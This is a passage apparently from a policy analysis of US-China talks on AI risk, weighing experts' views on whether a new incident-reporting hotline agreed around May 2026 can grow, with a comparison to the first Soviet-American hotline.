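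The Shenzhen summit fits this view. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China has little reason to help Washington keep that advantage, and the new chip restrictions made this aim obvious. McGuire still sees some value in the talks because they could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

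However, McGuire may be treating a temporary limit as a fixed one. Before May 2026, the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks for two years, and a sceptic could have said then that relations allowed nothing. A worse incident might change what leaders will accept. The governments also have not done everything that McGuire's limit allows. They could define a reportable incident, choose who answers the messages and test the channel with a made-up emergency without either country having to slow down.

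Experts could help with all of this, and Xiao had suggested joint exercises in May. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives a tense period would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An American company might hesitate to report a break-in if the details revealed how its model worked, and Chinese companies would have the same worry.

The channel could also make further steps less likely. Kingdon thought that policy windows often close when people believe they have dealt with the problem. Trump and Xi can now point to a dialogue and a hotline, even though neither government has publicly explained how the hotline would work. Sisson is more hopeful that a modest agreement could become a foundation for later ones. The history of the first Soviet-American hotline supports her view, because the two governments added an agreement on nuclear accidents eight years after setting it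 up.
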